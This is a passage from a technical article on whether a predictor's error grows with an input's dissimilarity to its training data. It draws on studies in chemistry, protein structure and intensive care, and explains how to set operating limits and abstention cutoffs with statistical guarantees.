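| West Virginia, without education; tested in Maryland | Changed relation | Add education as a variable | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | Inputs unseen in training | Collect data on older people | 66% → 73% |
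| Too many people aged 25 or under | Different mix of inputs | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

The first row also shows how a missing variable can look like concept shift. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. Without education in the data, people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states.

The choice of inputs also affects the result. In a test on satellite images, researchers decomposed the loss of a network trained to produce matching features for old and new images. Less of the loss came from shifted features, but more came from a changed relation between features and labels (concept shift), and the network did no better overall. A similarity score based on such features could rate many new images as familiar, so their errors would look like concept shift.

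The decomposition can't tell a changed relation from failed extrapolation among patients with almost no counterparts in the training data. It also doesn't separate wrong predictions from higher risk. In the example, the extreme patients' error of 0.20 is what correct predictions would produce if each patient had a 28% risk. The tester could address this second problem by decomposing the difference between the predictor's error and a refitted model's error, instead of the predictor's error alone.

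### Subgroups and variables behind the loss

A tenth decile can contain several kinds of unusual patients, and the predictor may fail on only one of them. The SHIFT framework from *Who experiences large model decay and why?* can look for that group in two stages:

1. It tests whether covariate shift, or concept shift, has caused a loss above a chosen size in any subgroup above a chosen size.
2. If so, it tests whether a change in one variable, or a small set of variables, is enough to explain the loss.

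SHIFT looks for a candidate subgroup in one part of the data and tests it on another. A variable that passes the second stage is only a possible explanation, and someone who knows the data still has to investigate it, as in the readmission case.

Finding the right subgroup can also lead to a better repair. A model trained in Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance was tested in Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average. SHIFT found a subgroup with a larger drop and identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75. Retraining it for everyone with all variables gave an AUC of 0.73 and made predictions worse for some people.

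These tests need many labelled cases. In one simulation, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed only for cases with extreme values of one variable, much like a problem confined to the tenth decile. With 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, while two general tests for distribution shift detected it in 26% and 6%. Hospital 4 has about 2,000 patients and a rare outcome, so failing to find a subgroup there would not rule one out.

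### Flat curves

A flat error curve shows that average error doesn't rise noticeably with this similarity score over the range of patients at this site, but the predictions may still be worse in some deciles than in others. If only 2% of the patients in the tenth decile die, predicting a 2% risk for each of them gives a Brier score of about 0.020. A predictor that keeps its usual Brier score of 0.037 in that decile has nearly twice that error.

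A model can also have similar Brier scores on two datasets but be poorly calibrated on one of them. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a predictor of lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its Brier score was 0.215 on the training data and 0.207 on 100 external patients, and its AUC barely changed either. But it overestimated the external patients' risk. The paper's correction lowers a predicted risk of 50% to about 26%. A quarter of these patients had the condition, so predicting a 25% risk for everyone would have given a better Brier score, 0.188.

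A stable AUC can be just as misleading. In one of the simulations by Nieboer and colleagues, the input had a weaker effect on the outcome in the external data, but the patients were more varied and so easier to rank. This offset the error from the wrong coefficient, and the AUC stayed at 0.92. Comparing it with the model-based benchmark of 0.96 revealed the problem.

The height of the curve also matters, because a curve that is flat at twice the internal error may mean that the predictor fails on everyone at the new site. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider poor performance on similar patients more worrying than on dissimilar ones, because it suggests that the predictions are unreliable even for the kind of patient the model was developed for. The tester should therefore plot the internal error alongside the deciles, with a benchmark for each.

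Finally, dissimilar patients at one hospital may differ from those at another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend confirming that performance is stable across several varied groups of patients before relying on it. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction* that the AUCs of clinical prediction models vary so much between settings that the AUC in a new setting remains highly uncertain, and that existing methods underestimate this uncertainty.

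## Where error follows dissimilarity and where it does not

Error rose with dissimilarity at all five hospitals in the heart-valve study and on most of the materials datasets that Schultz and colleagues tested. Other researchers have compared error with similarity for drugs, pollutants, protein structures and intensive-care patients. Some found a steep rise, and others found almost none.

### Drugs and protein structures

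*Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator* (Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues, 2004) was an early test in chemistry of whether error follows dissimilarity. The chemists used 20 sets of molecules whose biological activity the drug company Merck had measured. They held out some molecules, predicted their activity with a model fitted to the rest, and checked which measures of similarity were associated with small errors. The two measures that worked were the similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a chosen similarity.

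This result did not depend on the modelling method or on how the molecules were described. It held even when the similarity score and the model used different descriptions. But the trend was weaker for many of the training sets that contained diverse molecules.

Liu, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction and mechanistic analysis of drug-induced liver injury (DILI)*, predicted from a drug's structure whether it damages the liver. Their data contained 174 harmful drugs and 227 harmless ones. They left out one drug at a time, fitted a linear classifier to the other 400, and measured the left-out drug's average Tanimoto similarity to its five nearest training drugs.

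| Average similarity to the five nearest drugs | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 89% |
| Above 0.5 | 100% |

Calling every drug harmless would be right for 57% of the whole set, so the classifier had probably learned little about the most dissimilar drugs. The 100% is also somewhat uncertain, because few drugs are that similar to five others. If the top group contained 20 drugs, for example, the 95% confidence interval would start at 84%.

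Large neural networks show a similar decline in structural biology. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a small molecule, or ligand, bound to it. Škrinjar and colleagues built the benchmark Runs N' Poses to test whether these models do more than memorise. According to a review on PREreview, they sorted 2,600 complexes by how similar the ligand and its binding pocket were to AlphaFold 3's training data, then tested AlphaFold 3 and three comparable models.

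A prediction counts as a success if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and measured atom positions is within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) and a second score, for the contacts between ligand and protein, is above 0.8. Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* reports that the success rate fell almost linearly as similarity decreased, to about 20% in the group with the fewest similar training examples. Walters notes in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that below 80% similarity the models clearly fall short of the published success rates of 80% to 90%.

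The version of the benchmark on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page contains 2,073 complexes, each with at most 100 similar ligands in the training data. All were published after 30 September 2021. Testers often use a cutoff date like this to separate training and test data, but a structure published later can still closely resemble an older one. The results on that page date from February 2025. Walters reports in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* that two newer models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3, did well on several other benchmarks but still had difficulty with this one.

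An unfamiliar ligand doesn't always cause a failure. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* compares three co-folding models with an older docking program on molecules absent from the models' training data. AlphaFold 3 placed some ligands accurately even though they had little in common with any training ligand. But all the ligands bind to the same protein, Mac1. If a model's training data included Mac1 bound to other ligands, it already contained the binding pocket, and a score that compares only ligands understates how similar the task is to that data.

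### Pollutants and docking scores

Cordero Solano, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker relation between similarity and error in *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure*. They used a random forest and measurements from plants in Australia, Sweden and Switzerland to predict what fraction of a chemical passes through a wastewater treatment plant. The model's errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 0.67 means a prediction is off by a factor of about 4.7.

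They ranked the chemicals by Tanimoto similarity to the nearest training chemical and discarded the least similar ones in steps. Discarding 75% of them lowered the root mean square error only from 0.67 to 0.60. From these two figures we can work out the error on the discarded chemicals:

√[(0.67² − 0.25 × 0.60²) / 0.75] = 0.69

The most similar quarter therefore had an error of 0.60 and the rest had an error of 0.69.

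One reason for the small difference is that the model predicted poorly everywhere. It explained only 22% of the variation in outcomes, with an average error of 0.68. Predicting the average outcome for every chemical would have given an error of about 0.68/√(1 − 0.22) = 0.77. So even if the model had simply predicted the average for dissimilar chemicals, the error curve would have risen only slightly.

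*SurroDock* (Choi, 2026) reports a nearly flat curve for a much more accurate model. Docking programs estimate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein by trying the molecule in different positions in the binding pocket. The docking program AutoDock Vina took 18 to 56 seconds per molecule, so Choi built a neural network to predict its scores from the molecule's structure. Choi trained the network on 200,000 molecules for each of two shapes of the estrogen receptor and tested it on about 130,000 others.

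Choi scored each molecule by its average Tanimoto similarity to its 25 nearest training molecules. The average absolute error changed only slightly with this score and did not rise sharply even below a similarity of 0.3. Choi concludes that the model does not depend strongly on having similar molecules in the training data, but still recommends conservative limits and confirmation by real docking for dissimilar molecules.

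An average over 25 neighbours can hide one very close relative. A molecule with one neighbour at a similarity of 0.9 and 24 at 0.275 has an average of 0.30, the same as a molecule with all 25 neighbours at 0.30. Choi's curve doesn't separate these two cases, so it gives little information about what happens when a molecule has no close relative.

The molecules in this test also came from the same pool as the training molecules, a mixture of three public collections. In another of Choi's experiments, a model for the harder of the two receptor shapes was trained only on molecules from PubChem, one of the three collections. Its error was 1.10 kcal/mol in cross-validation and 1.98 kcal/mol on molecules from the other two collections. A flat curve within one pool therefore doesn't rule out a much larger error on molecules from elsewhere.

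### Six kinds of distance on one dataset

A curve can also be flat because the tester chose an uninformative score. Tetko, Sushko and colleagues (2008), in *Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis*, compared scores on a single dataset, the toxicity of 1,093 chemicals to a single-celled water organism. They applied 14 distances to 12 models. The distances were of six types:

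- the average Euclidean distance to the nearest training molecules
- the Tanimoto distance to the most similar training molecule
- leverage, a distance from the centre of the data that ranks molecules in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance
- the reconstruction error of a linear model that compresses the inputs
- a correlation that shows whether 100 neural networks give the new molecule the same pattern of predictions as a training molecule
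- disagreement, the standard deviation of several models' predictions for the new molecule

For each distance measure, Tetko and colleagues sorted the molecules by distance, cut them into groups of equal size and computed the spread of the errors in each group. They then used a bootstrap to test whether a separate spread for each group described the errors better than a single spread for all molecules. They accepted only groupings in which the errors grew with distance, so this method couldn't have revealed errors that shrank with distance.

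Disagreement separated small errors from large ones best. The table gives some of their results in logarithmic units of toxicity.

| Model | Data | Distance | Error in the nearest group | Error in the farthest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Training, cross-validated | Disagreement | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Neural networks | Training, cross-validated | Euclidean | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Linear regression | Validation | Disagreement | 0.36 | 1.2 |
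| Linear regression | Validation | Leverage | 0.50 | 0.66 |

An error of 0.19 is about as low as can be expected, because repeated laboratory measurements of the same chemical differ by 0.2 to 0.4. For the neural networks, the advantage of disagreement over Euclidean distance was much less clear on the validation data. Leverage did not separate the networks' errors on the training data at all.

Some of these failures came from faulty cross-validation. Many of the research groups had selected the input variables using all the molecules before leaving any out, which made the estimated errors too small and harder to predict from any distance. In the first analysis, 47 combinations of model and distance showed no significant relation between distance and error. When Tetko and colleagues repeated the variable selection within each fold, that number fell to 3, all using the same Euclidean distance.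 On this dataset, faulty cross-validation often hid a relation that the choice of distance mostly just strengthened or weakened.

Cordero Solano and colleagues also found that disagreement among the trees in the random forest predicted error better than similarity to the training data did. The error was below 0.5 for the quarter of chemicals on which the trees agreed most, compared with 0.60 for the most similar quarter. The model also explained over 40% of the variation in outcomes among the chemicals with the most agreement, so their lower error wasn't only due to their outcomes varying less.

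### Intensive-care patients

A predictor's curve also depends on whose training data the score refers to. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, studied 44,837 patients at Amsterdam UMC, OLVG and Maasstad, three Dutch hospitals. They fitted one model to each hospital's data and another to the pooled data from OLVG and Maasstad. Each model predicted whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it.

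One study scored patients at Amsterdam UMC by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the pooled data. As this score rose, the AUC of Amsterdam's own model fell. The three outside models had lower AUCs, but these stayed fairly steady. For patients above the 99th percentile of the score, all the models did worse by similar amounts.

The score measured distance from OLVG's and Maasstad's patients. Amsterdam's own model was the only one trained without any of those patients' data, yet it was the one whose performance followed the score. Unfamiliarity with those two hospitals can't explain its decline, although the more distant patients may also have been unusual in Amsterdam or harder for any model to rank. The score did describe the pooled model's training data, but similarity made little difference to that model's performance until the last 1%.

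The results for cardiac surgery explain much of the difference between the models. All the figures below are for patients at Amsterdam UMC.

| Model | AUC, all patients | AUC, cardiac surgery | AUC, other patients | Predicted risk, cardiac surgery | Predicted risk, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.765 | 0.773 | 0.681 | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Pooled | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.666 | 6.8% | 9.3% |
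| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.661 | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Maasstad | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.669 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Observed risk | – | – | – | 2.2% | 9.2% |

The pooled model ranked patients almost as well as the local one within each group, but its AUC across all patients was 0.054 lower. The overall AUC also includes pairs of one cardiac and one non-cardiac patient. The local model predicted 2.5 times as much risk for non-cardiac patients as for cardiac patients, while the pooled model predicted only 1.4 times as much. The actual ratio was about 4. Much of the local model's advantage therefore came from better reflecting the low risk of cardiac patients in Amsterdam.

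This advantage matters most in groups with both kinds of patient and disappears in groups with only one. Changes in AUC with similarity may therefore reflect a changing mix of patients. When Dam and colleagues excluded the cardiac patients, all the models performed about equally well.

The outside models' errors on cardiac patients look like concept shift, which the similarity score can't detect. Cardiac patients at OLVG had a risk of 4.3%, about twice the risk in Amsterdam. Dam and colleagues point out that OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive surgery and that each hospital follows its own strict protocol for admitting and discharging these patients.

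The fall above the 99th percentile is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the percentile refers to Amsterdam's 15,328 patients, only about 153 of them lie above it. At the average risk of 5.9%, about nine of those would have the outcome, which is too few to estimate the AUC precisely.

### How quickly outcomes change with distance

A simple calculation shows when error should rise with distance. Suppose a predictor estimates a molecule's activity from one training molecule at distance d. Let σ be the standard deviation of activity over all molecules, and let ρ(d) be the correlation between the activities of two molecules at that distance. The best linear estimate has a root mean square error of

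σ√(1 − ρ(d)²)

The error is close to zero when the correlation is close to 1, and it reaches σ, the error from predicting the average activity every time, when the correlation is 0. The error curve can therefore rise only over distances where the correlation falls.

| How activity changes over the tested distances | Correlation at the near end | Correlation at the far end | Error at the near end | Error at the far end |
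|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually but a lot | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.31σ | 0.95σ |
| Hardly at all | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.31σ | 0.37σ |
| Abruptly, even between near neighbours | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95σ | 0.99σ |

Real predictors use many training molecules at once, but the same reasoning broadly applies. Sheridan and colleagues likewise found that, for their diverse training sets, similarity predicted error better in datasets where molecules with similar structures more often had similar activities. When a curve is flat, the size of the errors also needs checking, since the last two rows are both nearly flat but the errors in one are about three times as large as in the other.

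Before drawing an error curve, a tester can use the training data to check whether outcomes differ more between less similar cases. The tester computes the distance between every pair of training cases, groups the pairs by distance and averages the squared difference in outcome within each group. If this average doesn't grow with distance, the chosen similarity score probably won't separate small errors from large ones for any predictor that relies on near neighbours.

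### Activity cliffs

Chemists call two nearly identical molecules with very different activities an activity cliff. Such pairs can cause large errors even in the most similar decile, which flattens the curve.

Physical properties can change just as abruptly. Pyridine differs from benzene only in having a nitrogen atom in place of one carbon atom and its hydrogen. *What is a property-based similarity?* (Tetko, 2006) lists a logP of 2.13 for benzene and 0.65 for pyridine. LogP is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a substance's concentration in an oily solvent to its concentration in water, so this ratio is about 30 times higher for benzene.

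The way molecules are described can also create cliffs. Cordero Solano and colleagues had usable measurements for 1,037 chemicals, but their model's fingerprints took only 909 distinct values. Chemicals with the same fingerprint must get the same prediction, even if their real outcomes differ. When they do differ, the model has an error at distance zero that more similar training data can't remove.

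### Features that the score ignores

A predictor can also be right about inputs that are far from its training data in ways that don't matter. Tetko illustrates this with an outcome that depends only on the sum of two variables:

y = exp[−(x₁ + x₂)²]

Suppose (0, 0) is a training point, with an outcome of 1.

| New point | Distance from (0, 0) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.99 | 0.14 |
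| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 1 |
| (10, −10) | 14.1 | 1 |

The nearest point has a very different outcome, while the two distant ones have the same outcome as the training point. A predictor that has learned to add the two variables will be right at (10, −10), and its error will follow the difference in x₁ + x₂ rather than the Euclidean distance.

Something similar may explain the flat SurroDock curve. Choi notes that AutoDock Vina's scores are sensitive to a molecule's size and to how strongly it repels water. A large, oily molecule could get a typical score for its size even if it shares few fingerprint features with the training molecules. Adding structural keys and general physical and chemical properties to the fingerprints raised the share of variation the model explained from 57% to 82% for the harder receptor shape. A Tanimoto score that ignored those properties would miss much of what the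 model relies on.

Tetko argues that similarity should depend on the property being predicted. He compares molecules by the pattern of errors that a group of neural networks makes on them. When the networks predicted logP, the closest molecules to benzene were toluene, anisole and chlorobenzene. When they predicted molecular weight, the closest was pyridine, even though its logP is very different from benzene's.

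### Narrow ranges and near-duplicates

Even with a good score, a test set may cover too short a range of distances to show error rising. The range can be much wider in use, as the toxicity data show. Tetko and colleagues applied their neural networks to two large lists of industrial chemicals, one from the United States and one from Europe. On each list, the networks' predictions disagreed by more than one logarithmic unit for over a quarter of the chemicals. In the data used to build the networks, they disagreed that much for only two molecules.

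An error curve based on the original molecules would therefore have included almost no chemicals like those in that quarter. Tetko and colleagues warn that the real errors on those chemicals could be even larger than their method predicted.

Near-duplicates can make error rise with dissimilarity even when the predictor does no worse on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a tenth of the test cases are copies of training cases that the predictor has memorised. Its error is 0 on the copies and 0.10 on the rest, however similar they are to the training data. If the tester groups the cases into deciles from most to least similar, error is 0 in the first decile and 0.10 in the other nine. Once the tester removes the copies, error is 0.10 at every level of similarity.

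Memorised cases can greatly lower a model's measured error. SurroDock's error for the harder receptor shape was 0.39 kcal/mol on its own training molecules and 0.94 on new ones. Copies of training molecules in the test data would therefore have lowered its measured error for the test molecules most similar to the training data.

Removing exact copies is often not enough, because a test set can contain many close variants of the same molecule. In one test, Liu and colleagues clustered the drugs so that any two with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.5 ended up in the same fold. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of harmful and harmless drugs classified correctly, was 0.71 in this test and 0.76 on randomly chosen drugs, many of which may have had a close relative in the training data. The difference is small compared with the variation between folds, but it is in the expected direction.

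### Forecasts for whole datasets

Tetko and colleagues tried out the kind of forecast described earlier, which weights old errors by the make-up of the new dataset. They assigned an error to each range of disagreement using cross-validation, placed the molecules of two validation sets in those ranges, and combined the errors:

forecast = √[(σ₁² + … + σ_M²) / M]

Here σᵢ is the error assigned to molecule i and M is the number of molecules. For example, a molecule got an error of 0.25 if the models' predictions for it differed by less than 0.15, and 0.80 if they differed by more than 1.1.

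Error forecasts based on each distance were correctly higher for the second validation set than for the first. Forecasts based on disagreement among the 100 neural networks were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. Those based on disagreement among all the research groups' models were off by 0.12 to 0.16 and were usually too high. Because all the toxicity measurements came from a single laboratory, the relation between structure and toxicity was unlikely to change.

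Similarity to the training data predicted error less well for Liu and colleagues. Their second test set contained 49 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration had recently classified. These drugs were about as similar to the training data as those in the first test set, so one would have expected a similar balanced accuracy, but it was 0.66 instead of 0.76.

The researchers suggest that the 49 drugs were harder to classify because experts had previously considered the evidence about them ambiguous. The two sets may also contain different kinds of drugs that happen to be equally far from the training data. Chance could explain much of the gap too, since accuracy measured on 49 drugs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

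Forecasts from a single distance between two datasets are even less reliable. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory and colleagues (2021) tested several common distances on image classifiers and found that none reliably predicted how much accuracy would change on a new dataset. The change in the classifier's average confidence predicted it better. A single distance mixes differences that affect the predictor with differences that don't, as Euclidean distance does in the example with the sum of two variables.

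### The objection that distance is the wrong question

These results support the more general objection that distance from the training data in some other space shouldn't matter if a model has learned the right features. Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks* argues that machine learning generalises broadly in other fields and should be able to do the same when predicting the activity of small molecules. It adds that a cautious applicability domain leaves only molecules for which simple interpolation works about as well as anything else, but chemists looking for new drugs need predictions outside that domain.

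*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the related point that an input can have unusual features without coming from a different source, and vice versa. Neither property determines whether the predictor gets the input wrong.

Both arguments count against rejecting inputs just because they are far from the training data. They are weaker against an error curve, because the tester measures the error at each distance instead of assuming that it rises. If the error stays low for dissimilar inputs, that is evidence that the predictor generalises, and the tester has no reason to exclude those inputs for being far away.

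Broad generalisation also has to be tested separately for each task. Co-folding models are large neural networks of the kind the objection is about, and their success rate still fell steeply on unfamiliar complexes. SurroDock's error hardly changed within its own pool of molecules, but a model of the same design did much worse when trained on only one of the three collections.

Disagreement between models partly addresses the objection, because it reflects what the models have learned from the inputs. In both chemical studies that compared it with distance, disagreement separated the errors better. However, models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

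Random forests have a particular weakness in measuring how far an input lies outside the training range. Each tree splits the data at values within that range, so beyond its outermost split it returns the same prediction however extreme the input is. Suppose no training patient has a blood value more than three standard deviations above the mean, and two new patients have values six and sixty standard deviations above it but are otherwise identical. Each tree then makes the same prediction for both. The trees therefore disagree equally about both patients, although a distance score would separate them.

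To check whether distance adds information beyond the models' disagreement, a tester can group the test cases by disagreement, then compare the errors of similar and dissimilar cases within each group. Distance adds information if the dissimilar cases have larger errors even where the models agree equally well.

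## Setting an operating limit from the error curve

Someone who has an error curve still has to decide how dissimilar an input can be before the system withholds the predictor's answer or sends the case for review. This cutoff is the operating limit. Setting it takes four steps:

1. Fix the highest error that users can tolerate.
2. Choose a cutoff on one labelled sample.
3. Confirm on another labelled sample that the error within the cutoff is tolerable.
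4. Report the coverage, which is the share of inputs the predictor will still answer.

Confirming the result on a second sample makes it less likely that a decile passes by luck. Suppose users can tolerate 10% wrong answers, and the true error rate in one decile is 12%. In a sample of 200 labelled cases, the observed error rate still has about a 22% chance of being 10% or less, which would let the decile pass. The chance of it passing on two separate samples of that size is only about 5%.

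### How much error to tolerate

If one wrong answer is as bad as having to do ten human reviews, and reviewers are always right, it is worth withholding the predictor's answer for review when that answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If reviewers get 5% of these cases wrong, the threshold rises to 15%.

Often nobody can quantify these costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead choose an acceptable error rate and try to answer as many inputs as possible without exceeding it.

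If the error is a Brier score, the limit should apply to the difference between the score and one of the benchmarks described earlier, because riskier patients have higher scores even when their predicted risks are correct.

### Average error or error in each decile

A limit can apply to the average error over all accepted inputs or to the error in each decile. Suppose 4% of answers are wrong in each of the first nine deciles and 20% in the tenth. The average is

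(9 × 0.04 + 0.20) / 10 = 0.056

A limit of 0.10 on the average error therefore includes the tenth decile, and would include it even if 64% of the answers in that decile were wrong. A limit of 0.10 on the error in each decile excludes it and reduces coverage to 90%.

Lowering the limit on average error solves only part of the problem. With a limit of 0.05, the predictor could still answer 60% of the inputs in the tenth decile, assuming the error is the same throughout that decile, because the low error in the other nine keeps the average within the limit.

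The average also changes with the mix of inputs. If 40% of a new site's inputs fall in the tenth decile's range, the average error becomes 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.104, which is over the limit. A limit on each decile is more robust, because if the error is at most 0.10 in every accepted range, the average is at most 0.10 for any mix of those ranges, as long as the error within each range carries over to the new site.

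An average can hide a high error rate near the cutoff. Schyman and colleagues give an example in which a cutoff at a Tanimoto distance of 0.6 had an accuracy of 90% and a coverage of 60%. A cutoff of 0.7 lowered accuracy to 88% and raised coverage to 75%, which they suggest may be worth the loss. But the accuracy on the additional molecules was roughly

(0.75 × 0.88 − 0.60 × 0.90) / 0.15 = 0.80

About 20% of the added predictions were therefore wrong, twice the original error rate. This figure is approximate because the percentages are rounded and the wider cutoff also changes the predictions for the other molecules.

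*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes the average error per answer from the total error, which counts withheld cases as zero. If the predictor answered only the tenth decile, 20% of its answers would be wrong, but the mistakes would affect only 2% of all inputs. A limit on the total error suits an organisation that can tolerate a fixed number of mistakes, but it allows the predictor to give very unreliable answers as long as it gives few of them.

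A limit on each decile needs enough labelled cases in every decile, and it can greatly reduce coverage when the curve is uneven. If the error is 12% in the fourth decile and 4% in the fifth to ninth, a single cutoff has to come after the third, which leaves 30% coverage. The tester should first label more cases in the fourth decile to see whether the high error is due to chance. If it isn't, the system can withhold answers in that decile alone.

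### Percentiles of the training scores

A simpler rule sets the cutoff at a percentile of the training scores. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the 90th. This rule needs no outcome data, and the percentile indicates roughly how often the system will withhold a prediction on familiar inputs.

But the rule doesn't account for error. Suppose one predictor fails on everything beyond the 70th percentile, while another predicts well at every distance tested. Both get the same cutoff at the 90th percentile. The first predictor then answers a fifth of familiar inputs badly, and the system withholds a tenth of the second predictor's answers for no benefit. The map cutoff described earlier has a similar weakness, because it shows how far from the training data the developers tested the model but not how well the model did there.

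A percentile is a reasonable temporary limit when there are no outcomes yet. Once outcomes are available, the tester can check the error on both sides of the limit and move it.

### Cutoffs with a guarantee

An observed error below the limit may be due to luck, so a stricter rule uses an upper confidence bound. If k of n accepted cases are wrong, the bound b with confidence 1 − δ is the solution of

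Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, …, k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer mistakes if the true error rate is b.

With no mistakes, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For 60 cases and 95% confidence, (1 − b)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so the upper bound b on the failure rate is about 4.9%. One mistake in 60 raises the bound to 7.7%, and three raise it to 12.4%. A bound of 1% requires 299 cases with no mistakes.

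The table applies this to the example above, with 200 labelled cases in each decile and a limit of 10%.

| Cases | Number | Wrong | Error | 95% upper bound | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of deciles 1–9 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 7.1% | Yes |
| Decile 10 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 25% | No |
| Deciles 1–9 together | 1,800 | 72 | 4% | 4.8% | Yes |
| All deciles together | 2,000 | 112 | 5.6% | 6.5% | Yes |

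A confidence bound doesn't fix the problem with averages, since the ten deciles together still pass.

Testing many cutoffs and picking the best one also makes a lucky result more likely. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a procedure that avoids this by testing the cutoffs in a fixed order:

1. Before looking at the labelled sample, list the cutoffs from strictest to loosest.
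2. Compute the upper bound on the error among the cases that the first cutoff accepts.
3. If the bound is within the limit, go on to the next cutoff. Stop at the first one that fails.
4. Use the last cutoff that passed. If none passed, withhold every answer.

With 95% bounds, the chance of choosing a cutoff whose true error exceeds the limit is at most 5%, however many cutoffs are on the list. This is because the procedure can't choose any such cutoff without accepting the earliest such cutoff on the list, and the chance of accepting that one is at most 5%.

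The same procedure works for a limit on each decile if the tester checks the deciles in order. With 200 cases, a decile passes the 10% limit if it has no more than 12 mistakes. A decile with a true error rate of 4% passes about 94% of the time, but nine such deciles all pass only about 57% of the time (0.94⁹). The tester will therefore often lose coverage unnecessarily unless each decile has more labelled cases.

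The strictest cutoff, which is tested first, must also accept enough cases. Even with no mistakes, bounding the error below 10% with 95% confidence requires 29 cases. If this cutoff accepts only 20, the procedure stops immediately and withholds everything.

Geifman and El-Yaniv earlier developed a similar guarantee using a different search. They tested it on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, ranking the images by the network's own confidence. They chose each cutoff using about 5,000 labelled images, with the guarantee set to hold at 99.9% confidence, and checked it on about 5,000 others.

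| Error limit | Error on the other images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

All three limits held, but the guarantee covers only the average error. Raising the limit from 1% to 5% added 17.4 percentage points of coverage, and about 23% of the answers on the added images were wrong.

The data used to design the similarity score or pick the list of cutoffs should be separate from the data used for the bounds. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do this in *SHIFT-JEV*, a study of language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as possible topics for a news article. They split their calibration data in half, using one half to fit a score that predicts mistakes and to propose cutoffs for it, and the other half to test those cutoffs in a fixed order.

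All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same population as the calibration sample. The 5% chance of failure allows for an unlucky sample, not for a change in the population. Saeed and colleagues set a limit of 10% wrong answers with 90% confidence, then tested their models on shifted data. The error exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with fewer than 3 expected without any shift. When they used the model's highest predicted probability as the score, the error exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 tests.

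### Guarantees for a different mix of inputs

Under covariate shift, a tester can use density ratios, as described earlier, to reweight the calibration cases to match the new site. With weights w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x), the estimated error among accepted cases is

Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where ℓᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the example where the tenth range grows from 10% to 40% of inputs, its cases get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the others get 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. With all inputs accepted, the weighted error is 0.104, so the tester can see that the average limit of 0.10 no longer holds. Withholding the tenth range brings the error back to 0.04, but coverage is now 60% instead of 90%.

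The 2,000 calibration cases now have an effective sample size of only about 1,000, by the formula given earlier. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise warns that large density ratios may require larger calibration samples. The margin of error in a bound from *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 4,000 here and would be 2,000 with equal weights.

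Researchers have recently turned such weighting into formal guarantees. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) credit 2025 work by Zecchin and colleagues and by Almeida and colleagues with high-probability guarantees under covariate shift. Almeida and colleagues' result can cover the error among accepted answers, but assumes the weights are accurate to a given degree. Bai and Jin also use weighting to extend their method to covariate shift.

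*Certify or Refuse* adds a requirement for coverage, because a system can meet an error limit by withholding nearly every answer, which makes it safe but useless. The paper's procedure certifies nothing unless it can show both that the error is below one limit and that coverage is above another. It uses labelled cases from the old setting to assess error and unlabelled inputs from the new setting to assess coverage.

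Estimating the weights is the difficult part. In simulations with 1,024 settings, the procedure certified a cutoff in 583 with the exact weights but in only 8 with estimated ones. Neither version broke its guarantee. The paper also proves that if the weights are unknown and limited only by a maximum size, no procedure can match the one with exact weights, however large the samples. A practical guarantee therefore needs further assumptions about how the inputs have shifted.

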